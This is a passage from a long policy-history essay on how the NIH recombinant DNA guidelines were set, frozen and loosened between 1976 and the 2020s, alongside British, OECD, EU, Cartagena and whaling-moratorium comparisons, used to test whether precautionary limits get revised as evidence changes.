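|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice on open benches, as in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that throws droplets into the air |
| P3 | Controlled entry, air flowing inward through the whole laboratory, and cabinets for all work with open vessels |
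| P4 | An isolated facility with air locks and showers, where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, with plasmids or viruses that do not spread easily to other bacteria |
| EK2 | K-12 or its plasmid weakened so that, in laboratory tests, at most one in 100 million keeps the inserted DNA alive outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

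Every permitted experiment had a P level and an EK level, so that one barrier could cover a failure of the other. If an accident released 1,000 bacteria of an EK2 strain, the expected number of survivors would be 1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00001, or one survivor in 100,000 such accidents. But a litre of dense culture holds about 10¹² bacteria, and pouring it down a drain would leave about 10,000 survivors. A weakened strain therefore protected much better against a splash than against a large spill.

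The required containment levels depended on the source of the foreign DNA. DNA from bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* in nature needed only P1 and EK1, because the experiment was unlikely to create anything new. Plant DNA needed P2 and EK1, DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates needed P2 and EK2, and bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. Primate DNA needed the strictest containment, because primate tissue was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people or genes that would work in people.

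The guidelines ruled out some experiments for the time being. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms or tumour viruses, clone the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum or snake venom, or make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species. They could not give microbes a drug resistance that the microbes could not acquire naturally if this would make the drug less useful. They could not release any recombinant organism into the environment. Unless the committee made an exception, they could grow no more than 10 litres of any recombinant that made a harmful product.

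NIH could enforce its guidelines only through its funding. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the research they paid for, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to turn the guidelines into law or extend them, but none passed. Some towns acted on their own. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had known anything about recombinant DNA. According to Talbot, they heard more than 75 hours of testimony and then recommended allowing the work, broadly under NIH's rules, with a few additions.

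### Looking for a human gene in 1976

In the autumn of 1976, nobody had isolated the human gene for insulin. A biologist looking for it could cut up all the DNA in a tissue sample, put the fragments into bacteria and search thousands of clones for the right one. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment, and the guidelines treated it strictly because some fragments might carry something harmful that nobody knew about.

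Human DNA counted as primate DNA, which required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Singer reports that by January 1977 NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system. That left P4 with EK2, and few P4 laboratories existed. Researchers could work at P3 with EK2 if they used embryonic tissue, which is less likely to carry viruses. They could also drop one level if they purified the gene to 99% and had evidence that the fragment held no harmful genes, but in practice the way to get a pure human gene was to clone it first. Once they had a well-studied clone free of harmful genes, they could move to P2 and EK1.

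That last provision set a condition for relaxing the limit on a single experiment. It specified what evidence she needed and how far the limit would fall, and she could produce that evidence herself while working within the limit.

The same rule affected Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard. *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), by the journalist Stephen Hall, recounts how the group took its search for the insulin gene to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British defence site, in September 1978. The work failed because the material was contaminated and the group cloned rat insulin instead. Scientists at the company Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre had already made human insulin in bacteria that summer. They had built the gene chemically, so they had no unknown human fragments to contain. The rules may have delayed Gilbert's group, but they did not stop anyone from making human insulin.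 Nobody knows how many less prominent experiments biologists dropped because of the rules.

### Why the rules stayed frozen

The committee had written that the guidelines would need review at least once a year, without specifying who could propose a change, who would decide on it or how. Fredrickson thought the text needed revising within six months of its publication, but it stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

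He partly blamed the choice of people who wrote it. They were mostly molecular biologists, and they had not brought in enough experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. This supports the dispersal claim, because the knowledge existed in 1975 but belonged to people in another field. Researchers had also asked for central decisions because they did not want colleagues at their own universities second-guessing their experiments. They were soon irritated that NIH had to approve every change to a project in advance.

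The committee began a revision in January 1977 and published a draft that September. At a hearing in December, critics challenged some of the lower containment levels, so NIH called more meetings on animal viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 it published a new proposal that filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. It mailed the proposal to more than 2,500 people and received 170 replies. The general counsel of its parent department held another hearing in September, and NIH issued the new guidelines on 22 December 1978.

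In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. Another plaintiff tried to block a safety experiment that two NIH virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, were planning with a tumour virus. In March 1978 a court refused to block the experiment, ruling that NIH had looked hard enough at the environmental consequences.

Fredrickson left out a procedure because he feared that imitating the regulatory agencies' elaborate formal steps would make the guidelines harder to change. But with no agreed procedure, critics could dispute the method as well as the content, and he writes that "due process" became the main target of opposition. NIH lost two years as a result of trying to stay flexible.

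### The procedure of December 1978

The new guidelines lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some entirely. They also set out how to change the rules from then on:

1. Anyone, inside or outside science, sends NIH a proposed change.
2. NIH publishes it in the *Federal Register* for comment at least 30 days before a regular meeting of the advisory committee.
3. The committee discusses the proposal and the comments in an open meeting where members of the public may speak, and then votes on a recommendation.
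4. The NIH Director decides and publishes the decision.

In June 1981 NIH delegated the decision to the head of one of its institutes, but the rest stayed the same.

The committee's membership also changed. It started with only scientists and added two lay members in 1976. From the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, ethics, public attitudes, the environment, public health or similar matters. Each university's biosafety committee, which reviewed experiments on site, needed at least two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community.

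This procedure could work far more quickly than an adjustment to the ozone treaty because one official could decide after taking advice. NIH published its proposal for a major change on 30 November 1979 and the resulting rule on 29 January 1980. Unlike the ozone treaty's panels, the committee also voted on the rule itself.

A drawback of this speed was that one agency both funded most of the research and set its limits. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. People have argued ever since about how far the rules were loosened for convenience.

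Each limit stayed in force until somebody proposed to change it. Such limits can persist simply because nobody with a reason to object takes part. But thousands of researchers had a strong reason to object to the recombinant DNA limits, and any of them could start the process of changing them by writing a letter.

### What the risk evidence showed

In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met with molecular biologists in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to pool what they knew about K-12. Most of the evidence predated the meeting. Singer's summary had noted that K-12 survives as it passes through a healthy bowel but does not normally settle there, and that a person who swallowed 10¹¹ particles of lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, had passed none that could be detected. Researchers had also moved genes from the dysentery bacterium into K-12 without making it cause disease.

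The participants agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting foreign DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. They reasoned that an epidemic strain has to survive the stomach, attach to the gut wall, outgrow the bacteria already there, do damage and reach the next person, and that one added gene would not supply all of these abilities. This was a strong argument that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but a weaker one that no laboratory worker would be harmed if their gut bacteria started to make a hormone, for example. It also applied only to K-12, so NIH held separate meetings on viruses and plant diseases.

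Rowe and Martin's team ran the most direct test. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn animals but does not appear to infect people. Because it infects mice very easily, a recombinant carrying it had a good chance of infecting an animal if any recombinant could. They put the whole viral genome into a weakened K-12 strain, fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for antibodies, which would show that the virus had got loose.

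To interpret the result, the team needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA is without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan, Rowe, Martin and colleagues, 1979) reported that injected DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus itself at infecting mice. Even so, injecting between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram was enough to infect a mouse. Mice that swallowed microgram amounts did not become infected.

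By these figures, injection was a harder test than feeding in the bacterial experiment. A microgram of polyoma DNA contains about 170 billion copies of the genome. A billion bacteria with ten copies each would carry 10 billion copies, or about 0.06 micrograms. That is at least 60 times the dose that infects by injection, but well below the dose that mice had swallowed without effect. An injection test of that size could therefore have come out positive, while a feeding test was bound to come out negative even if every bacterium burst.

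None of the mice became infected, whether they ate the bacteria or received them by injection. Bacterial viruses carrying two polyoma genomes joined end to end did infect some injected mice, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. The likely explanation is that a mouse cell can cut a complete genome out of a double copy but not out of a single one. So joining viral DNA to bacterial DNA made it much less dangerous, but not always harmless.

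The team published these results in 1979, after NIH had already lowered the levels once, in December 1978, so they can support only the later revisions. The 1974 letter had called for risk experiments, and it took nearly five years to get this one. But the 1976 rules allowed scientists to clone animal-virus DNA under P4 and EK2, and the team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Scientists could keep gathering evidence while the limit held, because for most experiments the guidelines governed how they worked and left them free to choose the question. An outright ban on cloning viruses would have been much closer to what the discovery claim describes.

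Other researchers tested the weakened bacteria. The best known was χ1776, a strain that the microbiologist Roy Curtiss designed to need nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory and to die in sunlight or bile. One team tried to establish it in germ-free rats and mice, which have no gut bacteria to compete with it, and recovered no live cells from faeces or tissue for up to two months. But Stuart Levy and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1980 that the strain survived longer in the gut if it carried a plasmid that many laboratories used, so the design had worked with a smaller safety margin than its certification implied.

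The remaining evidence was that nothing had gone wrong. By 1983, Talbot wrote, scientists had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, and no actual hazard had appeared. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability is probably below 3/n, so a million harmless clones suggest a risk below about three in a million per clone. This assumes someone would have noticed any harm, but nobody was checking every laboratory worker's gut for recombinant bacteria. Most of the clones were also in K-12 under containment, so they provided little information about other organisms or about work without precautions.

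### From maximum containment to exemption

Talbot lists 13 sets of changes to the guidelines that NIH published between April 1979 and August 1982, or about one every three and a half months counting from the December 1978 revision. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982), describes the largest of these.

In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. Many researchers now had only to notify their local committee instead of sending NIH the details of their experiments. In November 1980 NIH lowered the containment levels for more kinds of host cell. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for this. They had been applying the rules in laboratories, so in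 this case practical knowledge did reach NIH.

The biologist who wanted the insulin gene in 1976 would have seen her requirements fall like this:

| Date | Containment for a shotgun search of adult human DNA in K-12 | Who had to know |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | P4 with a weakened EK2 strain | NIH, in advance, and again for any change |
| January 1980 | P1 with ordinary K-12 | Her local committee |
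| July 1981 onward | None under the guidelines | Nobody |

Within five years, one kind of experiment moved from an airtight cabinet to an open bench. Cloning the botulinum toxin gene remained much more restricted. The 1976 rules forbade it, and by 1982 it was allowed only if the advisory committee reviewed it and both NIH and the researcher's local committee approved. The restrictions NIH kept were on experiments where the foreign gene itself was known to be dangerous.

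### The vote to keep the rules mandatory

The advisory committee came close to making the rules entirely non-binding. In April 1981 it discussed a proposal from the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice, lower the containment for most experiments and drop all penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter. A working group rejected the voluntary code, but in September the committee took up a revised version from Baltimore and drafted a proposal that would have replaced the prohibitions with advice against certain experiments, such as cloning toxin genes.

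NIH published the draft for comment on 4 December. Three days later it published an alternative by Susan Gottesman, who had chaired the working group. Her version kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments by NIH or a local committee. In February 1982 the committee that had proposed the draft voted 17 to 3 for Gottesman's version instead, and NIH issued it on 21 April.

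The episode is some evidence that the procedure did not automatically loosen the rules. The committee had drafted a voluntary code, but its members changed their minds after one member's alternative went through the same publication and comment. The outcome also depended heavily on who took part. With a different chair of the working group, the committee might have had only one text to vote on.

That June the committee also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, because its members thought the international convention of 1972 already covered this.

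### Gene therapy tightened the rules again

In the 1980s the committee began reviewing doctors' proposals to put recombinant genes into patients. Under the guidelines, NIH held each review in public, and it approved the first treatment trial in 1990.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) records that in July 1996 the agency proposed to abolish the advisory committee because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had to authorise every trial. After objections, NIH kept the committee but gave up its power to approve individual trials. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer with a metabolic disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania after doctors gave him a modified cold virus. NIH checked the records of trials with similar viruses and found that researchers had promptly reported to it only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. It then tightened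 its review and reporting rules. In 2019 NIH ended its separate review of gene therapy and left the work to the FDA and local committees.

The guidelines had required those reports all along. NIH could still revise its rules, but it was not receiving most of the evidence it needed to decide when to revise them, and it learned this only because a patient died.

### Fifty years on

The guidelines still bind every institution that receives NIH support for this kind of research, even on projects that other funders pay for, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Fredrickson wrote that the 1978 procedure allowed for the rules' "eventual elimination when the need passes", but NIH has instead kept and extended them. In 2013 it added molecules that scientists make from scratch. In 2024 it set minimum containment for gene drives, which are genetic changes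 that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows (NIH, 2024). That revision took effect almost 14 months after the proposal was published in August 2023, far longer than the major changes of 1980 took.

In 2025 NIH began requiring institutions to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees' meetings (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

On 19 August 2026 NIH released a draft policy that will replace the guidelines when it is final, and asked for comments until 19 October (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new policy would cover research with biohazards in general and match oversight to risk. It would also give local committees more duties, and the draft proposes a centre to analyse data on laboratory incidents (CITI Program, 2026).

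The most important difference is what triggers the rules. Since 1976 the guidelines have applied to an experiment because of the technique it uses. They did not cover a laboratory that grew a dangerous natural microbe without altering its DNA, although other safety standards did. They did cover a harmless recombinant until NIH exempted it. This made sense when nobody understood the technique. NIH made it tolerable by adding exemptions, and it revised the containment levels, the committee and the procedure many times before it proposed to replace the trigger.

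## Whether evidence drove the loosening, and how it crossed borders

Fredrickson and many of the biologists involved thought that experiments and years of accident-free work had shown that the early fears were exaggerated. Two scholars of the episode, Susan Wright and Sheldon Krimsky, thought that scientists had declared the matter settled on thin evidence, partly to protect their research. If Wright and Krimsky were right, the case is weaker evidence against the lock-in claim than it seems, because the same pressures could remove a limit that the evidence supports.

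### Two accounts of the relaxation

By 1986 Fredrickson's view was close to the official one. *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, which the consultant Geoffrey Karny wrote for UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, cites the risk studies, the advice of infection specialists and the lack of reported harm. The World Health Organization had also concluded that the work did not need specially designed laboratories.

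Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that nobody resolved the technical problems, and that governments, corporations, scientists and parts of the public settled the issue by exerting their interests. Her earlier book, *Molecular Politics* (1994), sets out the evidence at length. It examines three meetings at which specialists assessed the hazards, in Bethesda in August 1976, Falmouth in June 1977 and Ascot, in England, in January 1978. In her account, the participants at Bethesda concentrated on whether the laboratory strain K-12 could start an epidemic, because they could give the public a confident answer to that. They gave less attention to the risks that recombinant bacteria might make a laboratory worker ill or pass their foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut. One participant remarked that this was molecular politics and not molecular biology, which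 gave Wright her title.

Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977 that the participants agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers from the meeting came out only in 1978. Some participants, including the population biologist Bruce Levin, told NIH that the meeting had not agreed on whether K-12 could pass foreign DNA to other gut bacteria. Scientists lobbying against the bills in Congress used Gorbach's letter much more than these objections.

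Krimsky had served on the Cambridge residents' board and later joined NIH's advisory committee. In *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), he stressed that the scientists' choice of questions had strongly shaped the answers, and that little of the evidence concerned anything other than the K-12 strain of *E. coli*.

### The order of events

If evidence drove the loosening, the evidence should have appeared before the rules changed, but if interests drove it, the rules should have changed when the pressure was greatest, whatever the evidence showed.

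| Year | Evidence on risk | Political and commercial pressure | NIH's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Bethesda meeting | Drug companies ask for changes | First guidelines |
| 1977 | Falmouth meeting | Bills in Congress would regulate the research | Revision begins in January; draft in September |
| 1978 | Ascot meeting on viruses; Falmouth papers appear | The bills fade | Lower containment in December |
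| 1979 | Polyoma virus results | Investors begin to fund many new firms | Small changes |
| 1980 | A weakened strain survives better than expected | Genentech sells shares to the public | Lower containment in January and November |
| 1981 | Still no reported harm | More firms raise money | Most K-12 work exempt from July |

Some of these dates don't fit Fredrickson's account well. The committee began its revision five months before the Falmouth meeting, and NIH lowered the containment levels for cloning viruses a few months before it had the results of the polyoma experiment. Much of the specialists' knowledge of K-12 was old, so the committee could reasonably act on it in 1977. But the decision on viruses rested mostly on the judgement of the experts at Ascot. Another problem is that NIH kept loosening the rules after Levy's team found that the weakened strain χ1776 was hardier than expected.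 Officials could answer that survival hardly matters if the bacterium is harmless, but the original case for lower containment had relied on both poor survival and harmlessness.

Wright's account also has a problem, because the threat of legislation was greatest in 1977 but NIH loosened the rules most after that threat had passed. She can reply that by then NIH no longer had to worry about alarming Congress. But if her account can explain loosening both under the threat and after it, the timing is not evidence for or against it.

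The commercial explanation fits 1980 better than 1977, when Genentech had only a small staff. NIH's rules did not legally bind companies without federal grants, so most of the pressure for looser rules came from academic biologists, who wanted to get on with their work. After 1978, people without that stake also had votes on the advisory committee. In 1982 the committee voted down the proposal for a voluntary code.

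By 1978 there was good evidence that K-12 could not cause an epidemic, and most of it came from people with no stake in cloning. The interests Wright describes probably explain why the rules loosened so quickly after that, and why the exemptions extended to other organisms, such as yeast, on less evidence. So the case gives some support to both accounts. NIH met the lock-in test by loosening a rule the evidence no longer supported, but it had help from thousands of people who wanted the rule gone.

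### What happened afterwards

The scientists' judgement about K-12 has held up. Laboratories have cloned DNA in it for half a century, and nobody has traced an outbreak to this work. Drug companies grow recombinant bacteria in tanks of thousands of litres to make insulin.

The Falmouth conclusion has held up less well as a general statement about joining genes. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had put a mouse immune-system gene into mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist it, including some that had been vaccinated. Inserting one gene had made an existing pathogen more dangerous. The specialists at Falmouth had considered only K-12, so the result does not contradict them, but it shows that their conclusion does not extend to all recombinant organisms.

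Another worry proved correct in gene therapy. UNIDO records that Hamdallah Zedan, of the UN Environment Programme, feared that foreign DNA might switch on a normally silent gene that was harmful, such as one that causes cancer. In 1986, long before doctors had any cases to go on, Elizabeth Milewski of NIH thought this unlikely to matter in microbes but a possible concern in gene therapy. From 2002 several children in a French gene therapy trial developed leukaemia because the virus that carried the treatment had inserted itself near a cancer gene and activated it. The trial had cured most of them of a severe immune disorder.

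### What the caution cost

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, gave the best-known estimate of the delay to research in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thought the 1975 Asilomar conference and the committee had probably set research back by no more than two or three years. He showed no calculation, and he was judging a committee he had served on.

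The figure is plausible as an upper limit. Biologists cloned many genes during the two and a half years in which the rules stayed frozen, so the average project can't have lost the whole period. One group at the University of California, San Francisco, lost a few months at most by breaking the rules. In early 1977 its members cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones, repeated the work with an approved plasmid and published that June. Groups that needed a maximum-containment laboratory lost more time, and no one has counted the projects that biologists never started.

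The FDA approved human insulin from bacteria in October 1982, four years after scientists first made it. Fredrickson even thought the committee had prevented delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory, because it reviewed companies' plans for large-scale production before other agencies were ready to.

Fredrickson, the official who ran the system, also makes the discovery claim in his memoir, writing that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Walters's estimate leaves out this drawback. But the polyoma team did run its experiment under containment, so the rules slowed the search for evidence without ending it.

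Walters thought the delay was worth it. In 1975 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and he believed that scientists who raised a danger early earned public trust. He contrasted them with the officials who had wrongly assured the public that donated blood was safe in the early years of AIDS. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause, but within a few years he was attacking the guidelines as a waste of time and money. Neither could show how the public would have reacted if scientists had kept quiet and an accident had followed.

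### How the rules spread without a treaty

NIH wrote rules for its own grantees, but by the early 1980s about 27 countries had guidelines on recombinant DNA, according to UNIDO. Most copied the American or British version. Canada, France, West Germany and the Soviet Union wrote their own, on broadly the same principles.

The rules spread mainly through scientists. Biologists from many countries had been at Asilomar, and they had reason to want the same conditions as their competitors. NIH funding also helped, since its grants supported some European laboratories, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). In June 1978 Fredrickson took the draft revision of the rules with him to China.

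In Europe, the scientists' own organisations filled part of the gap. The European Molecular Biology Organization set up a standing committee to advise on the research and ran the Ascot meeting with the Americans. The European Science Foundation, an association of national research councils, urged its members to follow common guidelines modelled on the British ones, but neither body could compel anyone to comply.

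In December 1978 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have obliged member states to require notification and approval of recombinant DNA work. Opinion on the risks was changing fast, and in 1982 the governments settled for a recommendation that laboratories notify a national authority. UNIDO describes the recommendation as non-binding, with an exception for work of very low risk. If the Commission had acted two years earlier, Europe might have had a binding directive based on the fears of 1975, and governments would have had to agree on any change to it.

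### Britain's risk scores

Britain set up its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976. Its members included scientists, people from industry and the public, and trade unionists representing laboratory staff. Wright credits the unions with keeping British policy distinct from American policy until about 1978, when worries about falling behind other countries brought the two closer.

The biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a new way for the group to assess experiments, which it developed in 1977 and 1978. Assessors multiplied three estimates:

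risk = access × expression × damage

Access is the chance that escaped organisms enter a human body and reach cells they could affect. Expression is the chance that the foreign gene works in its new host. Damage is the chance that its product then harms the person. Assessors chose a value for each, in steps that differed by factors of a thousand, and the result determined the containment level.

If a team puts a human haemoglobin gene into a weakened strain without trying to make the bacteria produce the protein, the assessors might set all three factors at 10⁻⁶, for a score of 10⁻¹⁸. If another team puts a toxin gene into the same strain and makes the bacteria produce the toxin, expression and damage rise to 1 and the score is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. The American rules of 1976 put human DNA near the top of the scale whatever the gene did, and in the mid-1980s Japan's rules still ranked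 experiments by the source of the DNA.

The British scheme was easier to update. If researchers learned that K-12 rarely survives in the gut, assessors could lower the access factor, and the containment level would fall for every K-12 experiment without a new set of rules. Fredrickson compared the British approach to common law, in which rules develop case by case, whereas the Americans had written a detailed code.

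The method was weak because its numbers were mostly guesses. If each of the three estimates were off by a factor of a thousand in the same direction, the score would be off by a factor of a billion. Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, which is false if, for example, the inserted gene helps the bacterium survive in the gut.

Britain's system had more legal force than the American one. Regulations of 1978 required everyone, including private companies, to notify GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive before starting the work. An employer who ignored the group's advice could face prosecution under the workplace safety law of 1974. Britain still loosened its controls on about the same timetable as the United States. In 1984 the government disbanded GMAG and gave its job to a committee under the Health and Safety Executive, on the view that the work did not carry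 unusual risks. The legal duty did not prevent changes to the containment levels, perhaps because they were set in advisory notes that the group could revise without Parliament.

Walters says that industrial countries relaxed their controls roughly in parallel. Fredrickson would explain this by the evidence, which was the same everywhere. Wright would explain it by competition, since no government wanted its scientists and firms to face stricter rules than their rivals. Japan, whose rules had been among the strictest, took longer. The differences between countries were useful because a stricter country could see that looser rules elsewhere had not led to accidents. Hayek relied on this kind of comparison between societies.

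### The OECD report of 1986

In December 1983 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich industrial countries, created a group of government experts to compare national rules and find common principles. The group's draft of June 1985 described the risks as small but proposed a general framework for controlling the organisms in factories and on farms. UNIDO reports that some American experts attacked the draft as too favourable to regulation and feared it would become an inflexible standard. The US delegation submitted a revision in December, and the group combined the two texts within days. The OECD's science policy committee approved the result in February 1986. Denmark, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain had been waiting for it before writing their own guidelines.

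*Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations* concluded that there was no scientific basis for laws aimed specifically at recombinant DNA techniques. It recommended ordinary good industrial practice for low-risk organisms in factories. It advised governments to judge releases into the environment case by case, and to move in steps from the laboratory to small field trials and then to larger ones. The OECD's member states adopted this as a recommendation, so no government had to follow it. The final text was close to what the United States was already prepared to do, which suggests how a common standard takes shape when the country with the most research can refuse it.

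### Cartagena and the European Union

The OECD's step-by-step advice did not settle the argument over modified crops. The European Community adopted binding directives in 1990, one on contained work and another on releasing modified organisms. Governments adopted a treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, in January 2000, and it came into force in September 2003. More than 170 parties have joined, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large growers of modified crops, have not.

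The importing country must give its informed agreement before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release, such as seed. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain. The procedure does not cover organisms for contained use in laboratories, so the treaty leaves most of the work that NIH's guidelines covered to national rules.

Under the protocol, an importing country may change its decision in light of new scientific information. An exporter may ask for a review if circumstances or the evidence have changed, and the importing country must give a reasoned answer within 90 days. The parties may also jointly exempt organisms that are unlikely to cause harm. This power could serve as a condition for relaxing the rules, but they appear never to have used it. The parties evaluate the treaty every five years, but they have no standing panel comparable to the ozone treaty's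 to report to them on the evidence, and the countries with the most experience of growing the crops do not vote.

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s and resumed in 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed more than 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that genetic modification is not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. But EU law still regulated organisms according to the technique used to make them, as NIH's guidelines did. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law also covered gene-edited plants. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules only in December 2025.

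This is much better evidence for the lock-in claim than anything in NIH's history. The same class of technique was loosely regulated in American laboratories by 1981 but strictly regulated in European fields for more than thirty years. Evidence partly explains the difference, because a plant in a field can spread and a bacterium in a flask usually can't. In British field trials that ended in 2003, fields of modified beet and oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, mostly because of the weedkillers farmers used with them. Many Europeans also objected to the crops for reasons unrelated to safety, including the power of seed companies, and no experiment could have removed those objections.

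The American biologists who wanted looser rules were numerous, respected and entitled to propose changes, whereas plant scientists and seed firms in Europe faced organised opponents, and few shoppers there saw any benefit in changing the law.

### What funding conditions can show about binding rules

In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation to treat two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH committee found that he had broken the guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects. Fredrickson approved penalties that affected his current grants and his chances of new ones for three years. The rules applied to Cline's work abroad because NIH funded him. They would not have applied to an Israeli or Italian doctor without American funding.

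The penalty worked well where it applied. The federal government paid for most of the research, and a biologist who lost NIH's support might lose a career. American firms mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, though some local governments required compliance, and UNIDO found no evidence that the firms had broken them. The firms also knew that Congress might legislate if they were careless.

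These conditions made revision much easier than under a treaty. An NIH director could relax a limit without another government's consent, whereas the ozone treaty's parties have to bargain over every change. No country had accepted the limit in exchange for another's promise, so none had grounds to complain when the United States relaxed it.

The case therefore suggests that experts can set a cautious limit before they know the risk, keep learning while it holds and then loosen it, if the people it burdens can propose changes and someone has the authority to accept them. It provides little evidence that states would keep a binding promise to one another while a rival gained from breaking it. The voluntary pause of 1974 is the closest thing to a test, but it lasted only months and involved a small number of laboratories whose leaders mostly knew each other.

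The regime also never had to tighten its limits on K-12 worldwide. If the polyoma experiment had shown that cloned viral DNA spread easily from bacteria to animals, NIH could have stopped its grantees at once, but a private laboratory in a country without binding rules could legally have carried on.

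## Treaties whose rules were not revised when the evidence changed

A defender of treaties could blame Europe's thirty-year delay over modified crops on European politics. Whaling and cannabis are more troubling evidence for the lock-in claim. In both cases, states had an expert body and a way to change their rules, but a limit still outlived the evidence for it, for decades in the case of cannabis.

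### A whaling ban with a review date

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling under a convention of 1946. It keeps its detailed rules, including catch limits for each species, in a document called the Schedule. Members can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority of those voting, and the convention requires them to base amendments on scientific findings. A change takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies governments, unless one of them objects (International Whaling Commission, 2010). A government that objects in time is not bound by the change.

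In the early 1980s the Commission set a separate limit for each stock, meaning a group of whales of one species living in one area. Its procedure depended on estimates of each stock's size and how many whales it could sustain, which scientists often could not supply. For 1982/83 the Schedule let hunters take 7,072 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere and set the limit for several other stocks at zero "pending a satisfactory estimate of stock size".

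In July 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season, one vote more than the 24 they needed. The new paragraph, printed in the Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, applied to that season "and thereafter", with no expiry date. The Commission promised to keep it under review and, by 1990 at the latest, to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

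The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two main reasons for the moratorium. Scientists lacked the information to apply the existing procedure, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could supply the missing information but could not settle the disagreement.

The Commission's scientific committee then spent eight years designing a procedure that would work with poor data. It needs only records of past catches and survey estimates of how many whales there are, with their margins of error. For any given stock size and growth rate, the catch limit is

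L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54, and zero otherwise

where P is the number of whales now, D is that number as a share of the stock before whaling, and μ measures how fast the stock can grow. Suppose a stock has 100,000 whales, 80% of its original size, and μ is 0.02. The limit is 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 100,000 = 1,560 whales. If the stock has fallen to half its original size, the limit is zero.

Nobody knows P, D and μ exactly, so the procedure calculates L for the full range of plausible values, gives more weight to those that fit the data, and picks a limit a little below the middle of the results. With very poor data, much of that range lies below the 54% cut-off and the limit is zero. The limit also starts to shrink after eight years without a new survey. Hunters who want to catch more whales therefore have to pay for better evidence. Hammond and Donovan write that the committee tested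 the method extensively in computer simulations, including against errors in the catch and survey figures.

This was a well-designed relaxation condition. According to the US National Marine Fisheries Service, the committee unanimously recommended it in 1993. The Commission did not adopt it that year, and Philip Hammond, the committee's chair, resigned in protest. In 1994 the Commission accepted the method but decided not to use it until members had agreed on inspectors and observers to check that hunters kept to the limits.

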